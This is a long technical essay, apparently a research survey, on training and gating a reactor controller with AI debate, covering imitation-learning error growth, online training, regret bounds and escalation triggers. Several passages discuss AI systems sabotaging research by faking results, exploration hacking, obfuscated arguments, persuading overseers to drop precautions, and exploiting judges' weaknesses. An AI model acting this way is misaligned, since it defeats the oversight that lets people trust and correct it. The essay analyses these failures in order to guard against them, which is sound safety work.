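A debate version of DAgger would run the current policy in a simulator, hold debates about its actions in the states it reaches, train on the verdicts and repeat. At 40 seconds per debate, debating every step of one 1,000-step run would take about 11 hours in sequence, and 200,000 debates would cover 200 such runs. Developers would probably hold debates on only a sample of each run's steps. Some later versions of DAgger collect labels only where the policy seems uncertain or at risk, and doing the same here would also reduce the number of debates.

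All of this assumes that the overseer can label the new states well. A half-trained policy will drive the simulated reactor into states that no operator has seen, and the judge may be least reliable there. The policy would then learn the judge's mistakes from the extra debates. Human experts have a similar problem when they label actions for DAgger. Liu and colleagues warn that experts who label actions without being in control get no direct feedback, which probably makes their labels worse. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes it hard for people to give good corrections.

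A verdict also contains less information than a DAgger label. The expert in DAgger names the right action, whereas the judge in a debate only picks the better of the two proposed actions. If both debaters propose poor valve settings in an unfamiliar state, the policy is rewarded for the less bad one.

### Why continuous actions can be worse

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions are continuous, as with a valve that can take any position between closed and open, errors can grow exponentially instead of with the square of T. This can happen even in systems so stable that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all.

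The result applies to policies that learn only from recordings of the expert, when the developers don't know exactly how the system responds to actions. The policy must have no memory and be smooth, meaning that its actions change gradually as the state changes. It may add random noise to its actions, but the noise can't depend on the state. For some systems, the error of any such policy in operation after T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

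The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. Each has two measurements, x and y, which should both be zero. With one choice of the proof's constants, system A changes as follows when left alone:

next x = 1.2x + 0.3y
next y = −0.3x + 0.6y

The term 1.2x makes x grow, but a positive x also pushes y down, and y then pulls x back. The expert cancels the effect of y on x and corrects x directly. In the recordings x is always zero already, so they show the cancellation but not the correction. The policy copies the cancellation, which removes the pull that kept x stable, and has to guess the correction. If its guess is to add a × x, then

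in system A: next x = (1.2 + a) × x
in system B: next x = (a − 0.95) × x

For x to shrink, the number in brackets must be between −1 and 1. System A therefore needs a value of a below −0.2, and system B needs one above −0.05. No value works for both, and the recordings don't show which system the policy is controlling. The best compromise is −0.125, which makes x grow by 7.5% per step in either system, or about 1,400-fold in 100 steps. Any small error in copying the expert can move x away from zero and start this growth.

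In a simulated test based on this proof, the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings fell during training while its performance in operation got worse, so engineers who looked only at the recordings would have thought it was improving.

Systems that are unstable without control are even harder. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some of them, no method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid exponential growth in error, whatever kind of policy it produces. A reactor that can overheat by itself may well be one of these systems.

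### Remedies, and a test on simulated plasma

If the developers know how the plant responds, they can restrict training to policies that keep it stable, and the exponential growth disappears. It also disappears if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's normal path. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies can help too, including policies with memory and those that choose randomly between quite different actions.

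Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues studied two practical remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). In one, action chunking, the policy outputs a sequence of actions and carries out several before it reads the sensors again. This keeps errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable by itself, because they have time to fade between decisions. Chunking performed very badly on a simulated running robot, which isn't stable by itself.

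One remedy for unstable systems is to add random noise to the expert's actions while recording what the expert intended to do. The noise pushes the system off course, mostly in the directions where errors would grow fastest, and the recordings show how the expert recovers. On a running robot, this worked about as well as DAgger without running the learned policy to collect data. For debate training, developers could disturb an existing controller in simulation and run debates on the resulting states. The method's guarantee requires smooth dynamics and an expert that keeps the system stable.

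*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation for why chunking helps. In its robot manipulation experiments, chunking mainly made up for policies' lack of the memory needed to copy experts who remember what they have just done. Given a long enough history of observations, policies that read the sensors at every step did best. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues found a benefit in one task because the training data was limited or the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. For a reactor, a longer history of readings looks safer than chunking, since a chunking policy can't react to a fault until the chunk ends.

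The closest test on a physical process comes from nuclear fusion research. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) simulated a one-dimensional plasma, where small disturbances can grow into large electric fields. The expert knew the full distribution of particle positions and speeds and cancelled the field exactly, while the learned policies had only four density sensors. One policy trained by behaviour cloning on 1,200 of the expert's runs, and another trained on 400 of those runs plus 800 from one round of DAgger. The cloned policy eventually lost control of the plasma, while the DAgger policy kept the electric energy much lower for much longer. Increasing the expert runs from 400 to 1,200 had only delayed the cloned policy's failure. The comparison covers just ten simulated runs, but both policies used the same amount of data, so the improvement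 must come from which states the data contained.

Xia and colleagues also prove that a tiny cloning error can grow exponentially in this plasma, even though the expert makes disturbances decay exponentially. If the error is instead small in the states the policy itself reaches, the field grows no faster than the ninth power of time. That bound holds only for a limited time, so the guarantee is still weak, though better than exponential growth. Their expert also has a formula for the right action in every state, which a debate judge would not have.

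### Why results for text models don't carry over

A language model picks each token from a finite list, so it can match an expert's choice exactly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning can then avoid the T² growth if it trains with the log loss, a penalty that rises as the model gives the expert's choice a lower probability. If the total reward for a run is capped and the same network makes every decision, the data needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to grow with the length of the run. They also show that asking the expert about new states can't improve on this in general without further assumptions.

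The proof assumes that the policy often makes exactly the same choice as the expert. With a continuous valve, choosing 41.3% when the expert chose 41.2% counts as a mismatch, even if the difference is harmless. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can get steadily closer to the expert's actions and still almost never match one exactly, so ε, as defined for text models, stays near 1. Rounding valve settings to whole percentages would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could themselves grow exponentially.

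But exponential growth is a worst case. Foster and colleagues also tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and the cloned policy did no worse relative to its expert in longer runs. Engineers would have to test in long simulated runs whether a particular plant behaves like the walking robot or like the plasma.

### Which results apply to debate rewards

A policy trained on debate verdicts doesn't necessarily copy anyone, so only some of these results apply to it. Much depends on whether the debates cover a fixed set of recorded states, as in the sepsis study, or states that the policy reaches in a simulator.

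| Result | Copying recorded actions | Debate rewards on recorded states | Debate rewards on states reached in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-ratio bound | Applies | Applies | Applies to differences between simulator and plant |
| T²ε bound | Applies | Doesn't apply directly; the cost could be higher | Doesn't apply within the simulator |
| Exponential growth in some systems | Applies | Applies if the records come from an expert and nobody knows how the plant responds | Not covered by the proof |

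The T²ε bound assumes that the policy stays in the expert's states until its first mistake. A policy trained on verdicts can leave them without making a mistake, because the judge may approve an action that the expert didn't take. Its error rate on the recorded states is then an even weaker guide to how it will perform over a whole run.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove the exponential result for any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including reinforcement learning with a known reward. Perfect verdicts on each recorded state would therefore not be enough. The proof would no longer apply if the debaters understood how the plant responds or could consult an accurate simulator, because they would add information the recordings lack.

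### A wrong reward or a wrong generalisation

A trained policy can do something harmful even if the judge's verdicts in training were all correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, collecting the coin was strongly correlated with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end instead. The reward was correct, but it couldn't distinguish the two goals in the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it "goal misgeneralization" when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

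If the reactor's flow meter was accurate in every debated state, a policy that keeps coolant flowing and a policy that keeps the meter's reading normal would choose the same valve settings and win the same debates. If the pump later slows while the meter is stuck at a normal reading, the second policy would leave the valve alone as the reactor heats up.

A skilled policy with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. It got stuck when they turned its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses.

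Developers can look for the cause of a harmful action by holding a debate about it in the state where it happened. If the judge approves the action, the reward was probably wrong, and the developers need a better judge. If the judge rejects it, the policy generalised badly and needs training in more states of that kind. A runtime debate could have stopped the action only if the policy had generalised badly, because a judge with the same blind spot would have approved it.

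### Broader simulation and harder cases

Before deployment, developers can reduce the gap by simulating a wider range of conditions and looking for states where the policy does badly. There is some evidence that this works. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples, avoid monsters, and pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on runs of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. One trained on runs of 100 steps, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

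The frequency-ratio bound shows why broader training helps. If developers raise the share of debated states with a given sensor fault from 0.1% to 5%, a permanent fault is only 20 times as common in deployment as in training. With an average training error of 0.1%, the bound then limits the policy's errors to 2% of decisions, where before it allowed errors in all of them. But 5% of 200,000 debates is 10,000, so covering twenty types of fault this way would leave no debates for normal operation. Those faults could also occur together, in 190 possible pairs. The average error would probably rise too, because the policy would have more to learn.

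Searching for hard cases uses the debates more efficiently. An algorithm could vary the simulated conditions until the judge rejects what the policy does, and developers could train the policy on the states it finds. But the search will also find states where the policy is right and the judge is wrong, and training on those would make the policy worse. Developers would need to check a sample of the rejections another way, such as by running the simulator forward to see whether the reactor overheats.

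This approach works best for shifts that the policy itself causes, because a simulator can follow the policy wherever it goes. The results on noise are encouraging for these shifts, since they suggest that training needs to cover only the directions in which errors grow, not every state. For rare faults, the approach works if engineers think of the fault and can model it. It helps least with changes in the plant that nobody modelled, such as a feedstock with an unknown impurity. The search can't find a hard case that the simulator can't produce, so there could be no debates about that feedstock until it was in the reactor.

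## Continuing to train on debates during deployment

Debates can also take place after the controller has acted. Debaters argue about each action using the plant's records, and developers retrain the policy on the verdicts. Slow debates then don't delay the control loop, and the debates cover states that the plant has actually reached. But a bad action takes effect before anyone can object to it.

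In the hypothetical reactor plant, the policy would set the valve every second while debates ran in the background, and developers would retrain it each night. Debating all 86,400 settings would use as much compute as a gate. Debating a random one in a hundred would mean 864 debates, which a single set of debaters could finish in 9.6 hours. The debaters would also know how the temperature changed after each setting, so they would have less to predict, but they couldn't tell from the records what a different setting would have done.

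The scheme resembles running DAgger on the real plant, with debate verdicts in place of an expert's labels. If a new supplier's feedstock arrives in the morning, the policy can start learning about it that night. Until then, it controls the plant without that training, so the scheme is acceptable only if a bad policy can't do much damage in a day.

### The low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, one of the three authors of the original debate paper, made this condition precise in 2021. He calls a setting low-stakes if only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. His argument that retraining is then enough has five steps:

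1. The harm from one decision is limited. Let U_t(a) be the expected value of the whole run if the policy takes action *a* at step *t* and an aligned controller, one that does what its owners want, makes every later decision. Between any two actions at the same step, U_t differs by at most ρ.
2. The retraining delay is limited. By the time the policy acts at step *t* + *k*, developers have trained it on everything up to step *t*.
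3. The training objective is perfect, so developers can calculate the differences in U_t.
4. The total loss is a sum of losses from single decisions. If a_t is the policy's action and a\*_t the aligned controller's, the loss is the sum of U_t(a\*_t) − U_t(a_t) over all steps. Handing control to the aligned controller after step *t* gives the value U_t(a_t), which equals U_{t+1}(a\*_{t+1}), so neighbouring terms cancel. The difference between a fully aligned run and the actual one remains.
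5. Training on the single-decision losses keeps their sum small.

The total loss compared with the aligned controller is known as regret. Christiano's target after T decisions is a regret of order

ρ × k × √T

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. The policy may do badly for a while whenever conditions change, but it keeps adapting, and each adaptation adds little regret.

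Nobody can calculate U_t, because some effects of a decision take years to appear. Christiano therefore settles for a policy that does as well as the aligned one by the best estimates available. Debate is one way to produce those estimates.

### Convex losses and neural networks

Only the last step depends on how the policy learns, and it has been proved only for convex losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so small downhill adjustments lead to the lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training can settle at one well above the lowest.

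Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for neural networks anyway. If training can't find the best possible network, that limit handicaps aligned and misaligned policies alike, so he thinks the fair comparison is with the best policy training can find. Anyone proposing a workable alignment method also has to explain why an aligned policy isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one, and Christiano argues that this explanation provides most of what the bound needs. He said he would change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise.

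Some newer experiments give reason for caution about continued training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in rotation. After each full cycle, they tested how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight. Models of every size, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually began to learn it less efficiently. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, while the 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh. The problem also appeared when the mix of languages stayed constant.

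Small networks are common in fast controllers, so a policy that developers retrain every night for years could run into this. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) found that networks kept their ability to learn much better when image and text tasks changed gradually than when they changed abruptly. A controller may therefore adapt more easily to slow valve wear than to a new feedstock. Neither experiment involved a controller. Researchers have partial remedies, such as resetting little-used neurons.

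These results don't refute Christiano, because the best policy that training can find would also lose its ability to learn. But that wouldn't help a plant owner whose policy no longer adapts.

### What the bound says about the reactor

Suppose the worst valve setting costs €0.01 in wasted coolant or poorer product. With nightly retraining, *k* is 86,400, so a bad policy can lose at most ρk = €864 between one retraining and the next.

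Over a year, the policy makes about 31.5 million decisions, and Christiano's bound, ρk√T, comes to €4.85 million. But if every decision were as bad as possible, the plant would lose only €315,360. The bound doesn't fall below the worst possible loss until T exceeds k², which would take about 237 years.

The theory of learning from delayed feedback gives a tighter result. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that with convex losses and a constant delay of *k* steps, the best achievable regret grows with √(kT) instead of k√T. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) covers varying delays, with a regret of roughly √(T + the sum of all delays). For the reactor, ρ√(kT) is about €16,500 a year, or 5% of the worst case. Treating each day as a single decision with €864 at stake gives the same figure (€864 × √365). Constant factors could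 raise the bound several times, but one of this size is at least informative.

Suppose that one valve action can destroy a €2 million vessel. Even if developers could retrain the policy after every decision, the bound for a year would be €2 million × √31.5 million, or about €11 billion, which is too large to be useful. A tighter bound wouldn't help much, because the policy would learn from the mistake only after the vessel was destroyed.

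The two cases can occur in the same plant. Closing the valve slightly may cost a cent at 80 °C but start a runaway reaction if the policy has already let the reactor get too hot. In Christiano's definition, ρ has to cover every state the policy might encounter, including those caused by its own earlier mistakes. The €864 figure is therefore valid only if something else, such as a safety filter or an automatic shutdown, reliably keeps the reactor out of the dangerous states. But if an unnecessary shutdown costs €5,000 in lost production and a single bad setting can trigger one, ρ is €5,000 and the yearly bound is again in the billions.

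In practice, engineers would switch back to an older policy after the first few shutdowns, which would keep the loss far below the bound. But they can do this only for failures they notice.

### A safety case built on online training

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues combined the low-stakes argument with debate in a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their setting, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman AI agent to do research, not to control a machine or a plant. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

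The argument rests on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to play the debate game close to optimally | Further training brings little improvement, and the models aren't holding back | Nobody knows how to show that they aren't holding back |
| Models that play this well make mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A proof about the debate protocol and reliable human judgements | The proof needs questions whose answers don't change with small errors, and people have systematic biases |
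| The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment | Online training, meaning continued training on debates about the agent's work | Updates must be frequent enough and must reach every copy of the model |
| The setting can tolerate an error rate of ε | An analysis of how many bad actions serious sabotage would take | Subtle sabotage could build up over a long time |

The third claim depends on online training. A model might behave well during training but differently in use, because it meets new situations or because it was faking good behaviour. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose debating every answer and action during deployment and retraining the model every *k* steps with the same reward as before, so that it is continually trained to be honest. The model's final paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several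 times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

Because debate isn't a perfect objective, the bound gains a second term:

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

The first term is the cost of adapting, and the second is the cost of mistakes that remain even when the debaters play well. The second term grows in proportion to T because more training on the same debates doesn't remove those mistakes. In the reactor, an ε′ of 5% would cost up to €15,768 a year at a cent per mistake. With a €2 million vessel at risk, ε′ would have to be below about one in three billion to keep the expected loss to one vessel per century.

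Buhl and colleagues state that this approach relies on three assumptions that remain open problems. First, developers need evidence that debaters aren't exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Second, the protocol must stop debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. Third, the human judgements that settle the debates must be right often enough.

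UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, posted a version online, where one commenter objected that a general solution to exploration hacking might be almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. One author agreed with another critic that the fourth claim was the weakest part, partly because a persuasive agent might get people to abandon the precautions. The author said they had spent less time on it because they ultimately want an argument for high-stakes settings.

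Later work has made the first claim look harder to establish. Guan and Hou trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the protocol envisaged in the safety case, and the models failed to learn it. The model that estimated the probability of each sub-claim didn't get reliably better, and its opponent, which was supposed to exploit bad estimates, hardly changed during training in the main run. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation, and much larger models might do better. The theory also has a gap, which UK AISI lists among its open problems. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially.

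The fourth claim would need a completely different argument for a plant, because developers can discard a suspicious research paper, but a valve setting takes effect immediately and nobody can reset a reactor every 12 hours.

### How judging errors spread

In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answer after each attempt, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time produces a policy that is wrong roughly 1% of the time. If *m* of the answers are false, a good learner makes about *m* mistakes plus a number that grows more slowly.

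In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that learning from debate can be much more fragile. Their learner never sees the right answer, only whether the judge found that the arguments supported an answer. For some problems, if the best learner would make *d* mistakes in total with a perfect judge, *m* wrong verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *m*. The policy's error rate can stay well above the judge's, however long training continues. The proof concerns yes-or-no answers and problems constructed to be difficult, so the effect might be smaller in a real plant. Still, developers can't assume that ε′ equals the judge's measured error rate.

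In the same paper, Lechner and colleagues question whether the debaters should compete while they are still learning what convinces the judge. In one constructed example, the right answer needed a different supporting argument for every new question, and the debater defending it had no way to know which, so its opponent could defeat correct answers. Competing debaters could be wrong half the time, while debaters that cooperated made at most one mistake. The researchers suggest that developers explore cooperative training, although this assumes that neither debater wants to mislead the judge.

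Training without an end date also gives the policy unlimited time to find the judge's weaknesses. A developer can stop offline training early, but online training has to continue for as long as the plant runs. The stable accuracy that Kenton and colleagues achieved with a critic in a limited run would therefore have to last for years.

### Damage that builds up slowly

Some damage looks harmless in each decision but adds up over many. Suppose the policy saves coolant by letting the temperature swing a little, and each swing adds to metal fatigue in the €2 million vessel. If the average cost is a cent per decision, no decision's cost exceeds ρ, but the vessel wears out after 200 million decisions, or a little over six years.

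Online training can prevent this if the judge counts the cent of fatigue. The verdicts would favour steadier settings, and the policy would learn to use them. If the judge doesn't notice the fatigue, it approves the swings in every debate and retraining reinforces them. In the bound, ε′ is 100%, because every decision contains the same mistake. The low-stakes condition still holds, but the objective is wrong. Christiano warned that a low-stakes world could deteriorate in a thousand small steps that people don't understand.

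A policy could also cause this kind of damage without breaking any rule. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal for tasks with many acceptable solutions, points out that a reward such as honesty leaves the system free to choose among them. A misaligned system could use that freedom to push in a harmful direction over time. For example, if the judge considers every valve setting between 38% and 42% equally good, its verdicts won't stop the policy from always choosing the one that wears out the pump fastest. The paper proposes another zero-sum game, designed so that at equilibrium the system doesn't exploit this freedom.

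For research agents, Buhl and colleagues reduce the danger by resetting the data centre between tasks, which makes harmful actions harder to coordinate. A reset can't undo fatigue in a plant's steel, but the plant could hold some debates about whole months of operation and give the debaters inspection results, such as measurements of cracks or wall thickness. A judge who can't detect one cent of damage might well notice the $25,000 that builds up over a month. However, these debates would produce very few verdicts and wouldn't show which of the month's 2.6 million settings to change.

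### Debating candidate actions in high-stakes settings

Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails where a few mistakes can cause great harm. Their main idea for such settings is to apply the same training methods to candidate actions before the system chooses one. The policy would propose several actions, and the system would learn from the verdicts of debates about them without carrying out the bad ones. The error rate among candidates would stay at ε, and generating many candidates could reduce the regret further. They think this might repair the third claim but only part of the fourth.

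In a plant, the controller can't act until the debates about the candidate actions have finished, so this is again a runtime gate, with the same outdated verdicts and need for a fallback. Examining ten valve settings every second would keep 400 debates running at once. Any retraining between the verdict and the action would add to the delay.

Repeated debates could make a gate like this very reliable if their misses were independent. If each debate missed one dangerous action in five, requiring 14 approvals would then reduce the chance of a miss to about one in six billion. But debates that use the same judge and the same sensors will often miss the same actions, and in those cases the extra debates add almost no protection.

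Buhl and colleagues also hope that people make fewer errors when an error would be more severe, so that the mistakes left after training are mostly harmless. This seems plausible for gross mistakes, such as shutting off the coolant completely. Near a temperature limit, where verdicts are fragile and errors do the most harm, the opposite may be true.

### Revalidating a policy that keeps changing

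An engineer might object to online training even in a low-stakes plant, because tests of a controller apply only to the version tested, and nightly training would produce a new version each day. Buhl and colleagues recognise a related problem in their own setting. Continued training could give the agent new abilities that let it commit sabotage with fewer actions, and an earlier analysis of what the system could do would then be out of date.

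One way to revalidate the reactor policy is to repeat the statistical test borrowed from approximate MPC, in which fresh debates check the policy's actions in random states. With 40 debates running at once, a team could do this every night, if it were satisfied with a test that measures only agreement with the judge. A review that includes simulated faults, a trial period and a signature from a safety engineer would take much longer, and the old policy would stay in control in the meantime. This increases *k*, and the regret bound rises with it:

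| Time between approved policies | Most a bad policy can lose in that time | Regret bound for a year, ρ√(kT) | Share of the worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | €864 | €16,500 | 5% |
| 1 week | €6,048 | €43,700 | 14% |
| 30 days | €25,920 | €90,400 | 29% |
| 180 days | €155,520 | €221,500 | 70% |

With a review every six months, the argument for online training is much weaker, and the scheme is close to ordinary offline training with occasional updates.

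Engineers can avoid part of this conflict by keeping the safety-critical component fixed. Hose and colleagues proved a guarantee for their plan-checking controller that doesn't depend on the network's quality, so it would still hold if the network changed overnight, provided the checker's model of the plant is accurate. Engineers would validate the checker thoroughly once, and again when the plant changes. The nightly tests would then only have to show that the new policy runs the plant well.

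Those tests should include faults that haven't happened recently. After a quiet month, nearly all the new debates will have been about normal operation, and neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new data. The policy could get better at saving coolant while losing its ability to handle a pump failure. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing simulated faults from the original training into each night's debates, but the policy will then adapt more slowly to current conditions at the plant.

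## Debating only the uncertain cases

A gate that debates every valve setting in the hypothetical reactor plant needs 86,400 debates a day, nearly all of them about routine settings. Debating settings afterwards can take less compute, but it can't stop a disastrous action. A mixed scheme starts a debate only when a quick test suggests the policy may be wrong, and lets every other action through immediately. Escalation means passing a case from the fast policy to the slower check, and the trigger is the rule that picks the cases.

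### The escalation loop

At each step, the controller does the following:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The trigger computes a score for the current state and the proposed action. This has to fit within the control cycle.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the controller carries out the action.
4. Otherwise the controller switches to its fallback, and a debate about the proposal begins.
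5. When the verdict arrives, the controller follows it if the plant is still in a similar state. If not, the fallback stays in charge and the policy makes a new proposal.
6. The state and the verdict join the training data, so that after the next retraining the policy may handle similar cases alone.

Suppose the trigger escalates 0.5% of the reactor's decisions. That means 432 debates a day, which take 4.8 hours in total at 40 seconds each. One set of debaters could keep up, and at 6 cents per debate the daily cost would fall from about $5,000 to $26.

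But the cases won't be evenly spaced. A pump fault that lasts ten minutes could set off the trigger 600 times, more than a day's allowance, so the controller would have to treat the fault as one case and hold one debate about how to respond. If all 432 cases occur at separate times, the fallback runs the reactor for 4.8 hours, or a fifth of the day, even though the trigger escalated only one decision in 200. False alarms therefore make the plant run worse unless the fallback runs it nearly as well as the policy does.

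The scheme also catches fewer hazards than a full gate. If the trigger flags 90% of hazardous actions and the debate rejects 80% of those it examines, together they stop 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Of every 100 hazardous actions, 10 never reach a debate and 18 get through one. Even perfect debaters couldn't raise the total above 90%. This calculation assumes that the debate works as well on escalated cases as on others, but a good trigger selects unusual states, where the judge may be least reliable.

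Most debates will be about harmless actions. If one decision in 10,000 is hazardous, the reactor's policy proposes about nine hazardous settings a day, so more than 420 of the 432 debates are about harmless ones. A judge that wrongly rejected 5% of harmless settings would block about 21 a day while stopping about six hazardous ones.

### What the trigger measures

Robotics researchers studied when to bring in an expert well before anyone applied the idea to debate. In DAgger, an expert labels the states that a half-trained policy reaches, but letting such a policy control a real machine can be dangerous. Several later versions let the expert take over when necessary, and they differ mainly in what triggers the takeover.

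SafeDAgger (2017) compares the policy's action with the expert's, and the expert takes over if the two differ by more than a set limit. To avoid consulting the expert at every step, a separate network predicts from the state alone whether the difference will exceed that limit. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) object in *EnsembleDAgger* that a single limit is too strict far from danger and too loose close to it.

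Menda and colleagues' own method also trains an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately, and measures how much their proposed actions differ. The policy keeps control only if the ensemble's average action is close to the expert's and the networks roughly agree. Menda and colleagues reason that experts avoid danger, so states unfamiliar to the networks are more likely to be dangerous. When they tested the two conditions separately, disagreement was the better guide. Disagreement is also convenient for debate because measuring it doesn't require an expert's action.

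A trigger with a single threshold can switch on and off repeatedly when the score hovers around it. LazyDAgger (2021) uses a high threshold for calling the expert and a lower one for returning control. In the reactor, using two thresholds would prevent a series of nearly identical debates.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that a familiar state can still be unforgiving. Moving a spoon towards someone's mouth needs precision however often a robot has done it. They therefore added an estimate of risk:

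risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Here Q is a trained network's estimate of the probability that the robot will complete its task after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later success counting for slightly less. A person takes over if the risk or the disagreement in an ensemble is too high.

Hoque and colleagues also set the thresholds from a budget for interventions. If the user allows interventions in 0.5% of steps, each threshold is set at the level that 0.5% of past states exceeded. Because either signal can call the person, the total could reach 1%, or go much higher if conditions change. In a study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best method, the robots' performance was 80% higher and the people's own performance was 58% higher.

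A reactor has no finishing point, so its risk network would have to predict something else, such as the chance of exceeding a temperature limit within the next hour. The network would also need examples of failures, most of which would have to come from a simulator.

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the system has strayed from the expert's usual path. Before training the policy, it uses recorded expert runs to compute a "tube", which gives a region for each moment of the run that should contain the expert's state with a chosen probability. The policy keeps control while the state is well inside the tube, even if its actions differ from the expert's.

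On a simulated running robot, this method switched between policy and expert an average of 84 times before the policy could control the robot alone. EnsembleDAgger needed 109 switches and LazyDAgger 536. But the finished policy scored about 9,100 points, compared with 10,800 for EnsembleDAgger and 10,200 for LazyDAgger. Lemmel and colleagues warn that too wide a tube ends training early and produces a worse policy. The method also requires knowing how far into a run the system is. That suits a batch reactor that follows the same recipe each time, but a continuous reactor would need a single region for normal operation instead.

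The policy's own confidence is the signal that takes the least compute to obtain. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a numerical policy can output a range of likely actions instead of a single one.

| Signal | What it requires | Hazards it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among models | Several separately trained policies | Errors that all of them learned |
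| Distance from training data | A store of earlier states and a good measure of similarity | Familiar states in which a small error is costly |
| Predicted risk | Examples of failures, real or simulated | Kinds of failure missing from the examples |
| The policy's own confidence | Nothing beyond the policy | Confident mistakes |

A trigger can combine several signals, as ThriftyDAgger does. This catches more hazards if the signals fail in different situations, but it also raises more false alarms.

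### Keeping options open while the slow check runs

A trigger is useful only if the machine can stay safe until the verdict arrives. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a drone controller to meet this requirement. Its slow check is a single language model, but a debate could replace it.

The fast part of the system checks whether the drone's current scene resembles those from earlier safe flights. A small language model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which the system compares with stored lists from those flights. It raises an alarm if the new scene is less familiar than about 95% of ordinary ones. The small model took 0.028 seconds on the drone's onboard computer, while GPT-4, accessed over a network and reasoning step by step, took 18.88 seconds on average.

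After an alarm, the slow model decides whether the drone should carry on or go to one of several recovery areas, such as another landing site. Many anomalies are harmless, so the alarm alone isn't a good reason to abandon a delivery.

The planner ensures that the drone can still carry out the slow model's choice when that choice arrives. It calculates one plan for the normal task and one for each available recovery area. The recovery plans must all begin with the same K actions, where K is the longest time the slow model could need, in control steps. The drone can then follow these shared actions without giving up any options, and in practice it usually slows down.

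Sinha and colleagues prove that this keeps the drone within its limits and always leaves at least one recovery area within reach. If the slow model chooses a recovery area, the drone arrives there within a known number of steps. The proof requires an accurate model of the drone, a workable plan at the start, and an answer within K steps.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen recovery area every time. A planner that prepared recovery plans but ignored the delay succeeded in 23%, and one that started planning only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the language model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 called for a recovery in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

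The simulations also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. GPT-4 took nearly 19 seconds, so the guarantee would have applied only if the planner had allowed for a much longer wait.

For the reactor, K would be at least 40 steps. The planner would need a sequence of 40 valve settings after which it could still cool the reactor fully, cut the feed or return to normal operation. If the reactor can overheat within a minute, there may be no such sequence, and the controller would have to choose a recovery action without waiting for the debate. The drone's alarm threshold would also be too sensitive for the reactor. Flagging 5% of ordinary states would trigger 4,320 debates a day, which would take 48 hours to run.

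### Selective debate in language models

Experiments on written questions suggest that skipping debates can make answers more accurate while using less compute. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had language models decide whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it, or has no relation to it. One model estimated the probability of each label. Two debaters then argued for the two most likely labels, and a stronger model judged the debate.

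| Cases debated | Answers improved | Answers made worse | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.562 |
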